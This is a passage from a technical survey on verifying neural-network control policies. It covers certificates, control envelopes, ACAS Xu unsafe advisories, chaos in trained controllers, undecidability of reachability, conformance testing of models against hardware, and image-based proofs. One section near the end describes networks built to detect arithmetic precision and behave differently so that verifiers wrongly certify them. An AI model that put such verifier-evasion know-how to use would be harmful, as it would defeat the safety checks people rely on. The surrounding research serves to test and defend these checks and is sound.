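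The largest system checked in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) is a robot arm with eight variables. The slowest part of that check took about 9.5 hours with the fastest method, while other methods exceeded a 12-hour limit. The check concerns a slightly different property, that *some* command makes V fall, so it does not verify a particular policy.

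### Reusing a proof by control engineers

For some systems, control engineers have already worked out which actions are safe, so nobody has to train a certificate. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, uses this knowledge in the form of a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies the allowed actions in each state. An engineer proves with a theorem prover that any controller following the rule keeps the system safe for unlimited time. The remaining check involves only the network, which must choose an allowed action in every state of the invariant set.

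Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a toy car. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds, and the position p has to stay positive. The envelope allows any velocity for which p + T·v > 0, so the car cannot reach zero before the controller acts again. The network passes if the velocity it outputs satisfies this inequality for every positive p. With T = 0.5 s and p = 2 m, the car may reverse at any speed below 4 m/s.

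This check is open-loop, but its requirement comes from a closed-loop proof. That is why it can guarantee safety when typical open-loop properties cannot.

Realistic envelopes contain squared speeds and many combinations of "and" and "or", which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, encloses the curved boundaries between straight lines and divides the problem into queries that an ordinary verifier can answer. If the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic checks it against the exact formula. This check involves only the network's few inputs, because a ReLU network is linear within each region Mosaic has to check. For one aircraft problem, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas a simpler way of expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

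That problem was vertical collision avoidance, in which networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight networks for an intruder in level flight, leaving out "clear of conflict" advice:

- The networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" never gave unsafe advice. Each proof took about 20 minutes.
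- The other six sometimes did. Mosaic listed every region of unsafe advice, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network, in about four to five and a half hours each.

In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network's next advisory was to descend at that rate, even though a safe advisory was available, and the aircraft came dangerously close to each other six seconds later.

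The complete list is useful for retraining or for deciding where a backup controller should take over. But the check covers every state in the invariant set, including any that real encounters never reach, so the number of regions doesn't measure risk. The two safe results also don't show that the whole system is safe, because a new advisory can switch control to one of the unsafe networks. When the intruder was climbing or descending, even the networks that had passed produced unsafe advisories.

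Although a network that steered a simulated airship performed very well on average, the same approach showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. Prebet and colleagues likewise found many counterexamples in two networks trained for highway driving.

### Repairing a policy that fails the check

When a check fails, changing the last action before the failure may be too late. A car, for example, may already be too close to an obstacle to stop. The developers then have to find an earlier action to change. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) automates this search when a policy divides the state space into cells and gives one command per cell.

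Their program, ReachECO, computes reachable sets forward until it meets a possible failure. It then looks for other commands that lead to a safe continuation. If it finds none, it goes back one step and tries again, looking one step further ahead. After changing the commands in the necessary cells, it resumes the forward calculation. If the sets stop growing, the repaired policy is safe for unlimited time.

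In a cruise-control task with two state variables, ReachECO repaired all five policies and proved them safe for unlimited time. With gaps of up to 100 m to the car in front, this took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the cells. Retraining the policies to avoid failures changed far more of their behaviour, and every retrained policy still failed in some simulated runs.

Another policy, for a simulated car, had completed 1,000 rollouts without a failure, but the reachable sets showed a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO repaired the policy in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, several of which the sampled runs had almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues do not know whether the original policy could fail there or whether the computed sets were too large.

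Even a proof for unlimited time becomes invalid if a new obstacle makes more states count as failures. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only in a box around the obstacle. They keep the certificate network's earlier layers and recalculate the last one by solving a linear optimisation problem, which is quick. If that fails, they also adjust the policy inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain both the certificate and the policy there. They then check that h cannot cross zero as the system enters or leaves the box.

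The tests covered four small control tasks, with five obstacles added to each. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes. After a second obstacle, repairs took 14 to 83 seconds, while retraining from scratch did not succeed within its two-hour limit on any of the four tasks. With all five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16% less reward on average than the originals.

### When no certificate turns up

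A failed search for an invariant set doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. The search may have tried the wrong shapes, for example. α,β-CROWN checks boxes, and no box is invariant for a moving, braking car, although the curved set where s ≥ v²/8 is. A car at the box's near edge leaves the box at the next step.

Song and colleagues deal with this by training a network to bend the state space in a way that a second calculation can reverse exactly. They look for an invariant box in the bent space and translate it back into a curved set in the original space. On 45 test systems with fixed policies, they found an invariant set every time, while a method adapted from earlier work found none. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the earlier method was designed to adjust the policy along with the certificate. It still shows that a method can fail on all 45 systems even though each has an invariant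 set.

An invariant set also has to contain the starting states that matter. Song and colleagues' sets were centred roughly where experts wanted them, but this does not guarantee that they cover every allowed starting state.

Mathematicians have proved that certificates exist for certain classes of systems that are safe with some margin, but these proofs may not give a practical way to find a certificate. No algorithm can decide safety in every case for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with switching.

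A rollout from an allowed start to a failure proves that no valid certificate can exist for those operating conditions. Without such a rollout, failing to find a certificate is at most weak evidence that the controller is flawed. It is still some evidence, because few neural controllers are safe for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues found it hard to extend their case studies for this reason.

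## Where does treating a learned policy as a dynamical system break down?

Treating a learned policy as a dynamical system breaks down most often when an evaluator uses one tested state to draw conclusions about nearby states. Some trained controllers amplify tiny differences until nearly identical runs diverge, and others issue sharply different commands in neighbouring states. If the policy has memory, acts randomly or is updated during use, the physical state alone doesn't determine what happens next. Adding the missing variables to the state solves this in principle but can make the state too large to analyse. Even for small, fully described systems, no algorithm can answer every question about which states are reachable.

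### What the view offers

A *dynamical system* is a state and a fixed rule that gives the next state. The closed loop fits this description if the policy and the plant never change and the state includes everything that affects the next state.

A *fixed point* is a state that the rule maps to itself, such as a pendulum balanced upright. An *attractor* is a state or set of states that nearby runs converge to, and it can be a cycle, such as a steady walking gait. The starting states that lead to an attractor make up its *basin of attraction*. This is also called its region of attraction, although *MORALS* (2023) uses "region" for any part of the basin that surrounds the attractor.

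These ideas let an evaluator describe all runs at once. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, do this for controllers whose formulas they don't know:

1. Divide the state space into cells and simulate a short run from every corner of every cell.
2. Draw a ball around each end point, large enough to cover runs from the states between the corners, and record which cells the balls touch.
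3. Find groups of cells among which the system can circulate forever. A group with no way out may contain an attractor.
4. Assign to each such group all the cells that lead only to it.

For a pendulum with a learned controller, a grid-based analysis found 98.5% of the true region of attraction, while a neural Lyapunov function found 30%. The analysis also showed how a learned controller parks a simulated car that cannot reverse. On a coarse grid, the attractor looked like a ring because a car that arrives with the wrong heading drives a loop to correct it.

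The number of simulation steps rose with the number of state variables, from 6.6 million for the two-variable pendulum to 520 million for the three-variable car and 2.1 billion for a four-variable robot. With a different controller for the car, the grid was too coarse, and the analysis produced a single "attractor" covering 74% of the state space, which barely narrows down where the car ends up.

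### How smoothness sets the spacing of tests

The balls in step 2 are the link between tested and untested states, and their size depends on the *Lipschitz constant*. This is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for every pair of states x and y

where f is one step of the closed loop. In other words, one step can make two states at most L times as far apart. After t steps the limit is Lᵗ.

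Suppose L is 1.1 and a test run ends 1 m clear of an obstacle after 100 steps. Differences can grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so the test rules out a collision only for runs that start within about 0.07 mm of the tested starting point. If the run lasted 50 steps, that distance would be 8.5 mm.

The number of tests then grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) gives a grid spacing of 2ε/√n, for n variables, that puts every state within ε of a test. The √n comes from the length of a grid cell's diagonal, because the state farthest from a test is at the end of that diagonal. The table applies this spacing to starting states that can vary by 10 m in each variable, with 1 m of clearance after 100 steps.

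| Variables | Tests if differences never grow (L = 1) | Tests if L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 69,000 |
| 2 | 64 | 9.5 billion |
| 3 | 729 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 6 | 4.8 million | 2.3 × 10³¹ |

These figures are pessimistic because they apply the worst stretching anywhere in the state space to every step of every run. The always-braking car is much less sensitive to small changes in its starting state. If it starts at 20.1 m/s instead of 20 m/s, it stops only about 0.5 m further on.

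Barrier certificates avoid the compounding, since the evaluator only has to check one step. If h(next state) exceeds λ·h(x) by a margin m at a tested state, the condition also holds at every state within

m / (L_h·(L + λ))

where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. In Mulagaleti and Del Prete's two-variable example, a margin of 0.01 covers a radius of about 0.003. An evenly spaced check needed between 2.1 and 2.8 million samples, depending on λ. Deep inside the safe set, the next state has further to go before it leaves, so the samples there can be further apart. Using this, Mulagaleti and Del Prete cut the number to between 110,000 and 270,000. They also give a version with random samples, but the number it requires still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

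All of this assumes the evaluator knows L. Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating it by simulating many pairs of states and taking the largest stretch. That gives only a lower bound, so the certificate may be wrong if the policy reacts more sharply somewhere between the sampled pairs. Vieira and colleagues also acknowledge that they have only an estimate in practice.

### Chaos in trained controllers

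The Lipschitz constant limits the worst case. The *Lyapunov exponent* λ (a different λ from the one in barrier certificates) measures the typical rate at which neighbouring runs separate, so a small difference grows roughly as e^(λt). If the exponent is negative, the runs converge. If the difference grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, the exponent is about 0.095.

A system has one Lyapunov exponent per state variable, and the largest determines how fast runs separate. If the largest is positive but the sum of all the exponents is negative, runs separate exponentially while staying in a bounded region, which is called *chaos*.

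In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured the Lyapunov exponents of controllers trained with the algorithms SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated tasks. They shifted the starting state by 0.0001 and tracked the difference between the original and shifted trajectories for 1,000 steps.

Without control, the largest exponent was zero on every task. On the three simple tasks, which involved a point mass or a cart with a pole, SAC and TD3 made runs converge, while Dreamer V3 produced mild chaos. Every algorithm produced chaos on all four tasks with a walking or running robot. In one case, changing the angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005° led to visibly different runs after about 50 steps and to different total rewards.

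An earlier paper, *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also found sensitivity to the starting state in some environments but not in others. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) attribute the difference partly to the reward. A reward for walking may specify only the torso's height, angle and speed, and so give the policy no incentive to control the other variables.

Researchers have tried two remedies. In the 2024 experiments, they trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on how far its predicted futures spread apart. GIFT instead fine-tunes a trained policy. It runs the policy from 128 starts, picks the run with the highest reward, and rewards the policy for following that run in every observed variable. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

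| Remedy | Controller and task | Largest exponent | Growth of a small difference over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Dreamer V3, walker standing | 0.169 → 0.065 | 21 million → 690 |
| Penalty | Dreamer V3, walker walking | 0.161 → 0.141 | 10 million → 1.3 million |
| Penalty | Dreamer V3, cart swinging up a pole | 0.015 → 0.024 | 4 → 10 |
| GIFT | SAC, humanoid walking | 0.192 → 0.003 | 210 million → 1.4 |
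| GIFT | PPO, walker walking | 0.046 → 0.053 | 95 → 190 |

The penalty lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but it stayed positive on six of them. GIFT lowered the exponent in 11 of 12 cases, often by a factor of ten or more with SAC, but the exponent stayed positive in all 12. Both studies trained only three copies of each controller, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

GIFT's results with SAC are impressive, and the humanoid also earned more reward, apparently because it fell less often. But a low exponent doesn't by itself show that a policy is safe, since a robot that has fallen over and lies still would also have one. PPO had low exponents on the humanoid tasks even before GIFT, while earning at most 84 of a possible 1,000 points.

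An evaluator cannot use the exponent in place of L to space out tests either. It is an average over long runs and applies to very small differences, so it can be close to zero even if differences grow by a large factor at one rare state. Young and Pugeault also warn that the fine-tuned policy may not converge from starting states that differ greatly from those that produced the reference run.

### What still works in a chaotic system

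Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a single run. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.192, an error of 0.0001 in the starting state grows to 1 in about 48 steps. With an exponent of 0.0034, the same growth takes about 2,700 steps.

The statistics of many runs can still be predictable. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) illustrates this with the logistic map, s′ = m·s·(1 − s), which is chaotic for some values of m. Two runs that start almost the same soon look unrelated, but over time they spend the same fraction of their steps in any given range of values.

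The rule of three still applies to a chaotic controller, since it relies on random sampling and makes no assumption about neighbouring states. Invariant sets also remain useful, because chaotic runs can stay in a bounded region forever. Chaos causes problems for methods that follow differences between runs over many steps. Forward reachable sets have to grow at least as fast as the runs separate. Directed search also lacks a consistent trend to follow. When Young and Pugeault gradually increased one perturbation to a walking robot, the total reward rose and fell erratically.

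Random noise can help by blurring the differences between neighbouring states. Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that if noise makes the distribution of next states change slowly enough with the current state, the distribution of total reward changes smoothly with the starting state. The proof does not cover chaotic systems without noise.

### When neighbouring states get different commands

Some policies have no finite Lipschitz constant. A policy with a fixed list of actions usually scores each one and picks the one with the highest score. If "left" scores 0.501 and "right" 0.499, a small change in the state can reverse the order and turn a full left into a full right. The closer the state is to a tie, the smaller the change needed, so no test spacing is fine enough to rule out a reversal between tested states.

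Switching between networks has the same effect. In ACAS Xu, the advice can change abruptly when another of the 45 networks takes over. Angles that wrap from 180° to −180° also cause jumps, which probably contributed to one of the ACAS Xu collisions. Vieira and colleagues join the two ends of the angle range in their grid, so that directions on either side of the wrap count as neighbours. That corrects the map of the state space, but the input still jumps for a network that receives the raw angle.

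Not every jump is a defect. Suppose a car that cannot stop has to pass an obstacle, and it passes on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. Its path has to jump between the two sides, because if it changed continuously with the starting position, some position in between would send the car into the obstacle.

An evaluator can handle jumps by splitting the state space along the switching boundaries and analysing each piece separately. If the choice of network depends on an earlier command, the state has to include that command. But the number of possible histories multiplies with each step. Choosing among five advisories at each of 20 steps gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences, although many may be impossible.

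A policy can also choose actions at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the scores. This makes the average behaviour continuous, but two runs from the same state can still follow different trajectories.

### What the physical state leaves out

If two runs can pass through the same state and then behave differently, the state is incomplete. The remedy is to enlarge it.

| What is missing | What to add | Cost |
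|---|---|---|
| Speed, if the evaluator sees only images | Several recent images | Thousands of pixels, or a compressed version that loses detail |
| Recurrent memory | The contents of the memory | 4,096 numbers in Dreamer V3's main memory |
| Commands already in a queue | The rest of the queue | 70 numbers for an arm with seven joints and ten commands left |
| Random choice of actions | Each random draw, as a disturbance | The worst case includes extremely unlikely draws |
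| Weights that change during use | All the weights, and whatever determines the updates | Roughly 140,000 numbers for a network with three layers of 256 neurons |

*Recurrent memory* is a set of numbers that a network carries from one step to the next. In the 2024 experiments, the physical systems had between 4 and 18 variables, but Dreamer V3's command also depended on its memory. Testing a physical state with one set of memory values therefore gives little evidence about how the policy will act in the same state with different values. Even a grid that split each memory variable into two ranges would have about 10¹²³³ cells, too many to test.

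The obvious way to reduce such numbers is to compress the state. *MORALS* trains a network to compress it to two or three variables, then maps the attractors in that smaller space. In *V-MORALS*, Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) do the same from short sequences of images, since a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. They tested whether the map could predict which starting states would end with a humanoid robot standing.

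With two numbers, the map built from the full state had an F-score of 0.91, and the map built from images had 0.54. The F-score combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1. With three numbers, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.84. When Aladin and colleagues added noise to the images, the image-based maps scored 0.30 or less.

According to *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026), earlier work proved that such maps can recover the true dynamics, given enough data and computation. The humanoid results show how much of the dynamics the maps can miss when data and computation are more limited.

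Accounting for a delay can add one variable to the state or very many. The braking car needed only one, the time until the brakes respond, because its command never changes. If commands vary and reach the motors 0.75 s late, a controller that runs 200 times a second has to include in the state the 150 commands that it has sent but that haven't yet reached the motors. In continuous time, the state has to include the full history over the delay, which makes it infinite-dimensional.

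When a policy commits to several actions at once, the evaluator can avoid storing the queue by treating each sequence as a single step and looking at the state only when the policy makes a new decision. The Lipschitz constants of the actions then multiply within the step, so ten actions at 1.1 each give a constant of about 2.6. The evaluator still has to check for failures in the middle of a sequence.

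Random choices are harder to reduce to a convenient form. Many policies draw commands from a bell curve, which gives every possible command some probability. If the evaluator allows all of them, the worst case is as bad as if an opponent controlled the motors. Excluding the unlikely commands makes the analysis useful, but the evaluator must then account separately for the small probability that one occurs. Recording the random-number generator's seed makes a run repeatable, but neighbouring seeds produce unrelated runs, so the result from one seed can't be used to predict the result from the next.

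### Policies that keep learning

A policy that learns during use changes the rule that determines the system's next state, so attractors and basins can move after the evaluator has mapped them. Including the policy's weights in the state makes the rule fixed again, but future training data then act as disturbances that nobody can list completely.

Freezing the policy and repeating the evaluation after every update is more practical. With a control envelope, evaluators only have to recheck the network.

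Researchers also use "dynamical system" for two things other than the closed loop. In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025) distinguish them as dynamics *on* the network and dynamics *of* the network.

In the first, each layer counts as a time step. Many networks compute a layer by adding a correction to the one before, h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)), which has the same form as the equation of a plant. But the network goes through all these steps to compute a single command, before the plant has moved, so stability in this sense is an open-loop property.

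In the second kind of dynamics, the state is the set of weights, and each training update is a step. A negative Lyapunov exponent here can mean that training settles on a particular solution, but it doesn't show that the resulting policy keeps a robot upright. The two kinds of dynamics interact with the closed loop only when a policy learns during use, because each command then affects the data that change the next commands.

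### Why no algorithm works for every network

Even when the policy is fixed, the state is complete and every step is continuous, whether the closed loop can ever reach a failure is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in finite time for every ReLU network. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024). The result holds even if the plant only adopts the network's command as its next state.

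Their proof turns computer programs into policies. A *two-counter machine* is a simple computer with two counters that hold whole numbers. Its program can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. It can still carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops.

The closed loop's state consists of three numbers: the current line p and the two counters. The network has to carry out one instruction each time it runs, so it needs to recognise which line it is on. For line k, it calculates

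r = ReLU(p − k + 1), a = ReLU(r − 2·ReLU(r − 1))

The result a is 1 if p equals k and 0 for any other whole number. To carry out "add one" on line k, the network adds a to the counter and to the line number. On every other line, this part of the network changes nothing. Similar parts handle subtraction and jumps.

For example, suppose line 0 adds one to the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is zero, and line 2 stops. The second counter stays at zero, so the state (line, first counter, second counter) goes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on, and never reaches line 2. The pattern is easy to see in this program, but no algorithm can decide reachability for every network. If reaching line 2 counts as the failure, such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

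A small network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights is enough for the proof, even with a single starting state. One hidden layer is also enough if the network has more inputs and outputs, because each pass through the loop can then compute one of the original layers.

Schilling and Zimmermann also found that the problem is *semi-decidable* for plants that switch between linear rules, such as simple models of adaptive cruise control. An algorithm can check one step, then two, then three, and will eventually find a failure if one is reachable, but it may run forever if none is. The problem is still undecidable for this class because the class includes the do-nothing plant.

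For these plants, each check up to a given number of steps finishes, so a time limit makes the question decidable. Akinwande and colleagues include one in their definition of the system.

The theorem also does not strictly apply to real computers, because they store numbers with limited precision. Three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible combinations, so a program could in principle run the system from each one until a state repeats. Coarse rounding makes this practical, as in Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu. Keeping the state within bounds is not enough to avoid the theorem, since a number between 0 and 1 with unlimited digits can encode a counter of any size.

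The theorem also allows for a proof that a particular policy is safe. It rules out only a tool that always succeeds, so for some networks even a perfect verifier with unlimited time would have to answer "unknown" or never finish.

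## Does a proof about the model hold for the real machine?

A proof carries over to the real machine only if the model allows for everything the machine can do. Mathematics alone cannot establish that, so engineers have to compare the model with measurements, and this comparison has the same limits as testing. It is manageable for a car's brakes but much harder for a camera. The proofs about camera-based controllers described below concern a second neural network that imitates the camera, rather than the camera itself.

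### Five assumptions behind one proof

Suppose the braking car now uses a camera to decide when to brake, and a tool has proved that it never hits the obstacle. The proof depends on five assumptions, any of which can be wrong.

| Link | What the proof assumes | What may happen on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The car is safe if it doesn't hit the obstacle | The car stops in time, but another car runs into it from behind |
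| Plant model | The brakes slow the car by 4 m/s² | On a wet road, they manage only 3 m/s² |
| Sensor model | The obstacle is visible in every image | Low sun hides the obstacle |
| Network as mathematics | The network in the proof is the one in the car | Conversion to another file format changed one of its operations |
| Network as computed | Arithmetic is exact | The car's chip rounds its results |

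If the requirement is wrong, the computed reachable set may still be right, but it can contain harmful states that nobody listed as failures. A gap at any other link can take the car outside the computed set, into states the proof does not cover.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm that grasps space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, such as avoiding collisions and applying the right force. The requirements looked satisfactory in simulation, but tests on physical hardware revealed limitations that they did not cover.

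### Leaving room for model error

Engineers can protect a proof against an inexact plant model by adding a bounded error to the model. A model that assumes a car brakes at exactly 4 m/s² might instead allow any deceleration between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s², changing from step to step. In the exact model, a car that starts 60 m away at 20 m/s is 28 m away at 12 m/s after two seconds of braking. In the new model, it can be 27 to 29 m away, at 11 to 13 m/s.

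The reachable set is larger, but the car is still provably safe, because even at 3.5 m/s² it stops within 57.1 m. If the engineers extend the range down to 3.2 m/s², the car may need 62.5 m and the proof fails. The error bound has to be wide enough to include the real brakes' deceleration, but a bound that is too wide makes the proof impossible.

*Conformance testing* checks whether the bound is wide enough. Engineers run the real machine, compute the model's reachable set for the same start and commands, and check that every measurement lies inside it. One measurement outside the set shows that the model is wrong. If they all lie inside, the test supports the model but doesn't prove it, because measurements can only approximate what a real system can do, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes.

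### A brake on a test bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied this to a car brake in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Each of their eight tests was a single braking from 100 km/h, with brake pressure and torque recorded 100 times over 1.5 seconds. The brake was cold in some tests and hot in others, and in some it had been wet or corroded.

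The model had six error terms, covering the pressure, the friction and the measurements. An optimisation program found small bounds on these terms for which the reachable sets contained every measurement from six of the eight tests. These sets also contained the measurements from the other two tests. This was a fairly easy check, since each condition in those two tests had also occurred in at least one of the first six.

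The method comes with a guarantee. If engineers fit m bounds to n tests, the probability that a new test of the same kind stays inside the model's predictions is, on average, at least

1 − m/(n + 1)

With six bounds and six tests, this is 14%, and reaching 95% would take 119 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests can demonstrate the method but cannot give a useful guarantee. Every test also used the same pressure command, so the guarantee would not extend to gentler or repeated braking.

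The team then doubled the gain of the pressure controller, a small software change. In the next test, between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the recording, the pressure rose faster than the model allowed. A safety proof based on the old model would not have covered the car during that time. The team widened the model's bounds to include the new test, but the updated model is based on only one run of the new software.

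They also proved that if each part's model contains everything the part can do, joining the models produces one that contains everything the whole system can do. A carmaker could therefore model a supplier's hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone. For the brake, the joined model was valid but gave wider predictions than a single model of the whole system.

### What a larger set of recordings can support

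In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) had far more data from an industrial robot arm. They fitted seven bounds to 200 recordings of about half a second each. For those numbers of bounds and recordings, the formula guarantees that the resulting models contain 96.5% of new recordings on average, and they contained about 98%.

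This still means that about one recording in 50 fell outside the model's predictions. The arm did not necessarily do anything dangerous in those recordings, but no proof about the model would cover them. The team also points out that the guarantee no longer holds if the operating conditions change. So even when a proof about the model is exact, the claim that the model matches the machine is a statistical estimate, with the same weakness as the rule of three.

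Some requirements also need a stricter match, called *trace conformance*, in which the model can reproduce whole runs. For a simulated pendulum, the models contained 99% of new runs when the team checked each moment separately, but they could not reproduce any of those runs as a whole. Such models are enough to prove that the pendulum never passes a certain angle, but not to prove a claim about the order of events, such as the earlier requirement that a magnet return within two seconds of straying. In these experiments, requiring trace conformance hardly enlarged the reachable sets.

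### Why camera images are harder

An evaluator can describe the braking car's starting states with two ranges, one for distance and one for speed, but camera images have no such description. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. Nearly all of them are noise, and nobody has a formula that picks out the ones that look like a runway.

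According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the usual workaround is to allow small changes to each training image. That covers pixel noise, but not a skid mark or a change in the light.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried a different approach on TaxiNet, a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on its wing. Their method replaces the camera with a network that generates images:

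1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, at different positions and headings on the runway.
2. Train a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from the originals. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers that stand for everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible.
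3. Connect the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
4. Divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, compute the range of steering angles over all the images the generator can produce there, and then every cell the aircraft could enter next.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little time to turn. For starts within 10° of the right heading, the computed set shrank to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there.

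### Which images does the proof cover?

The guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the generator is unlikely to reproduce the 10,000 training images exactly, so strictly speaking the proof probably covers none of them. They measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. Most were close, but the distance between two images does not show how differently the controller would steer.

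One of their generators produced only views between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on it would have left out every view with a dash, and the aircraft might then have entered cells that the analysis never marked. The team noticed this and used another generator. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because images at the ends contained artefacts. This was reasonable, but it means that the evaluators' judgement partly determined what the proof covered.

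The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. The Hamilton-Jacobi analysis of a taxiing aircraft bounded the estimation error instead of modelling images, but it too measured that error on simulated images.

### Newer image models

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), by Cai, Fan and Bak, analysed several steps together, which reduced the error that builds up. In one test, a simulated car had to brake for an obstacle it saw through a camera, and the analysis left 38% of the car's starting cells undecided.

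In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided all of those cells by adding a backward analysis and other techniques. They also trained a new kind of image generator in which each extra number is a physical quantity with a stated range, to account for changes such as lighting. A GAN's extra numbers have no physical meaning, so an evaluator cannot tell which conditions a proof covers.

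The table compares the results for the braking car. Similarity measures how well the generated images preserve the structure of the originals, and a value of 1 means the images are identical.

| Image generator | Similarity | Analysis | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | 0.449 | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | 0.449 | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
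| New generator, colour | 0.823 | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The only complete result therefore relies on the poorer images, which matched the average brightness of the scene but lost its structure. With the better images, nearly all the undecided cells were ones the team had not yet analysed. They had used 550 hours of graphics-processor time and estimated that the full analysis would take about 3,600.

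For the colour version, they also replaced the original distance-estimating network with a simpler type that is much easier to verify, so the proofs cover a different policy. A larger network of the original type estimated distances more than twice as accurately, but the tool verified only 10 cells with it in about ten hours, compared with 120 for the simpler one.

A failure found this way also needs checking, because a camera might never record the generated images that cause it. Bak and Tran replayed the aircraft collisions they found with the original networks for a similar reason. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators only on simulated images, and they say no formal guarantee connects the generator to a camera.

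### When the computer rounds

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. In the common single-precision format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the exact answer needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. Suppose the braking policy computes its command as

4 × ((16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216)

This is always 4 m/s² in exact arithmetic, so the earlier safety proof applies, but a single-precision chip computes it as zero and the car never brakes.

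An attacker might write such a policy deliberately, though nobody would do so by accident. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or the order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verification tools they tested were vulnerable. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because the difference arises on the machine that runs the network. Some hardware also adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so the same input can give slightly different outputs.

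A verifier's claims can also be wrong for ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) started from an already trained network and found inputs for which this happened.

For a controller, rounding matters most when two actions have nearly equal scores. A proof still holds if its margin is larger than the largest possible rounding error, but calculating that error requires knowing the hardware and software. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a fixed number of decimal or binary places, as a promising alternative because its rounding errors can have a known limit.

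File formats can introduce another difference. Verifiers typically check a copy of the network saved in the ONNX format. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX doesn't formally define its operations, and that its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence. Two programs could therefore interpret the same file differently.

In 2026, the verification competition VNN-COMP changed how it checks counterexamples because of such numerical differences. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the specification. Suppose a network's output has to stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99995. One tool could correctly prove that the output stays below 1 while another submitted the input that gives 0.99995, and both answers could have counted as correct.

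Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 every submitted input had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers ran each input through the network in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the requirement with zero tolerance, the counterexample overruled any tool that claimed a proof. If the output fell short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools' proofs. This does not remove the problem entirely, because the organisers' own run also rounds its results.

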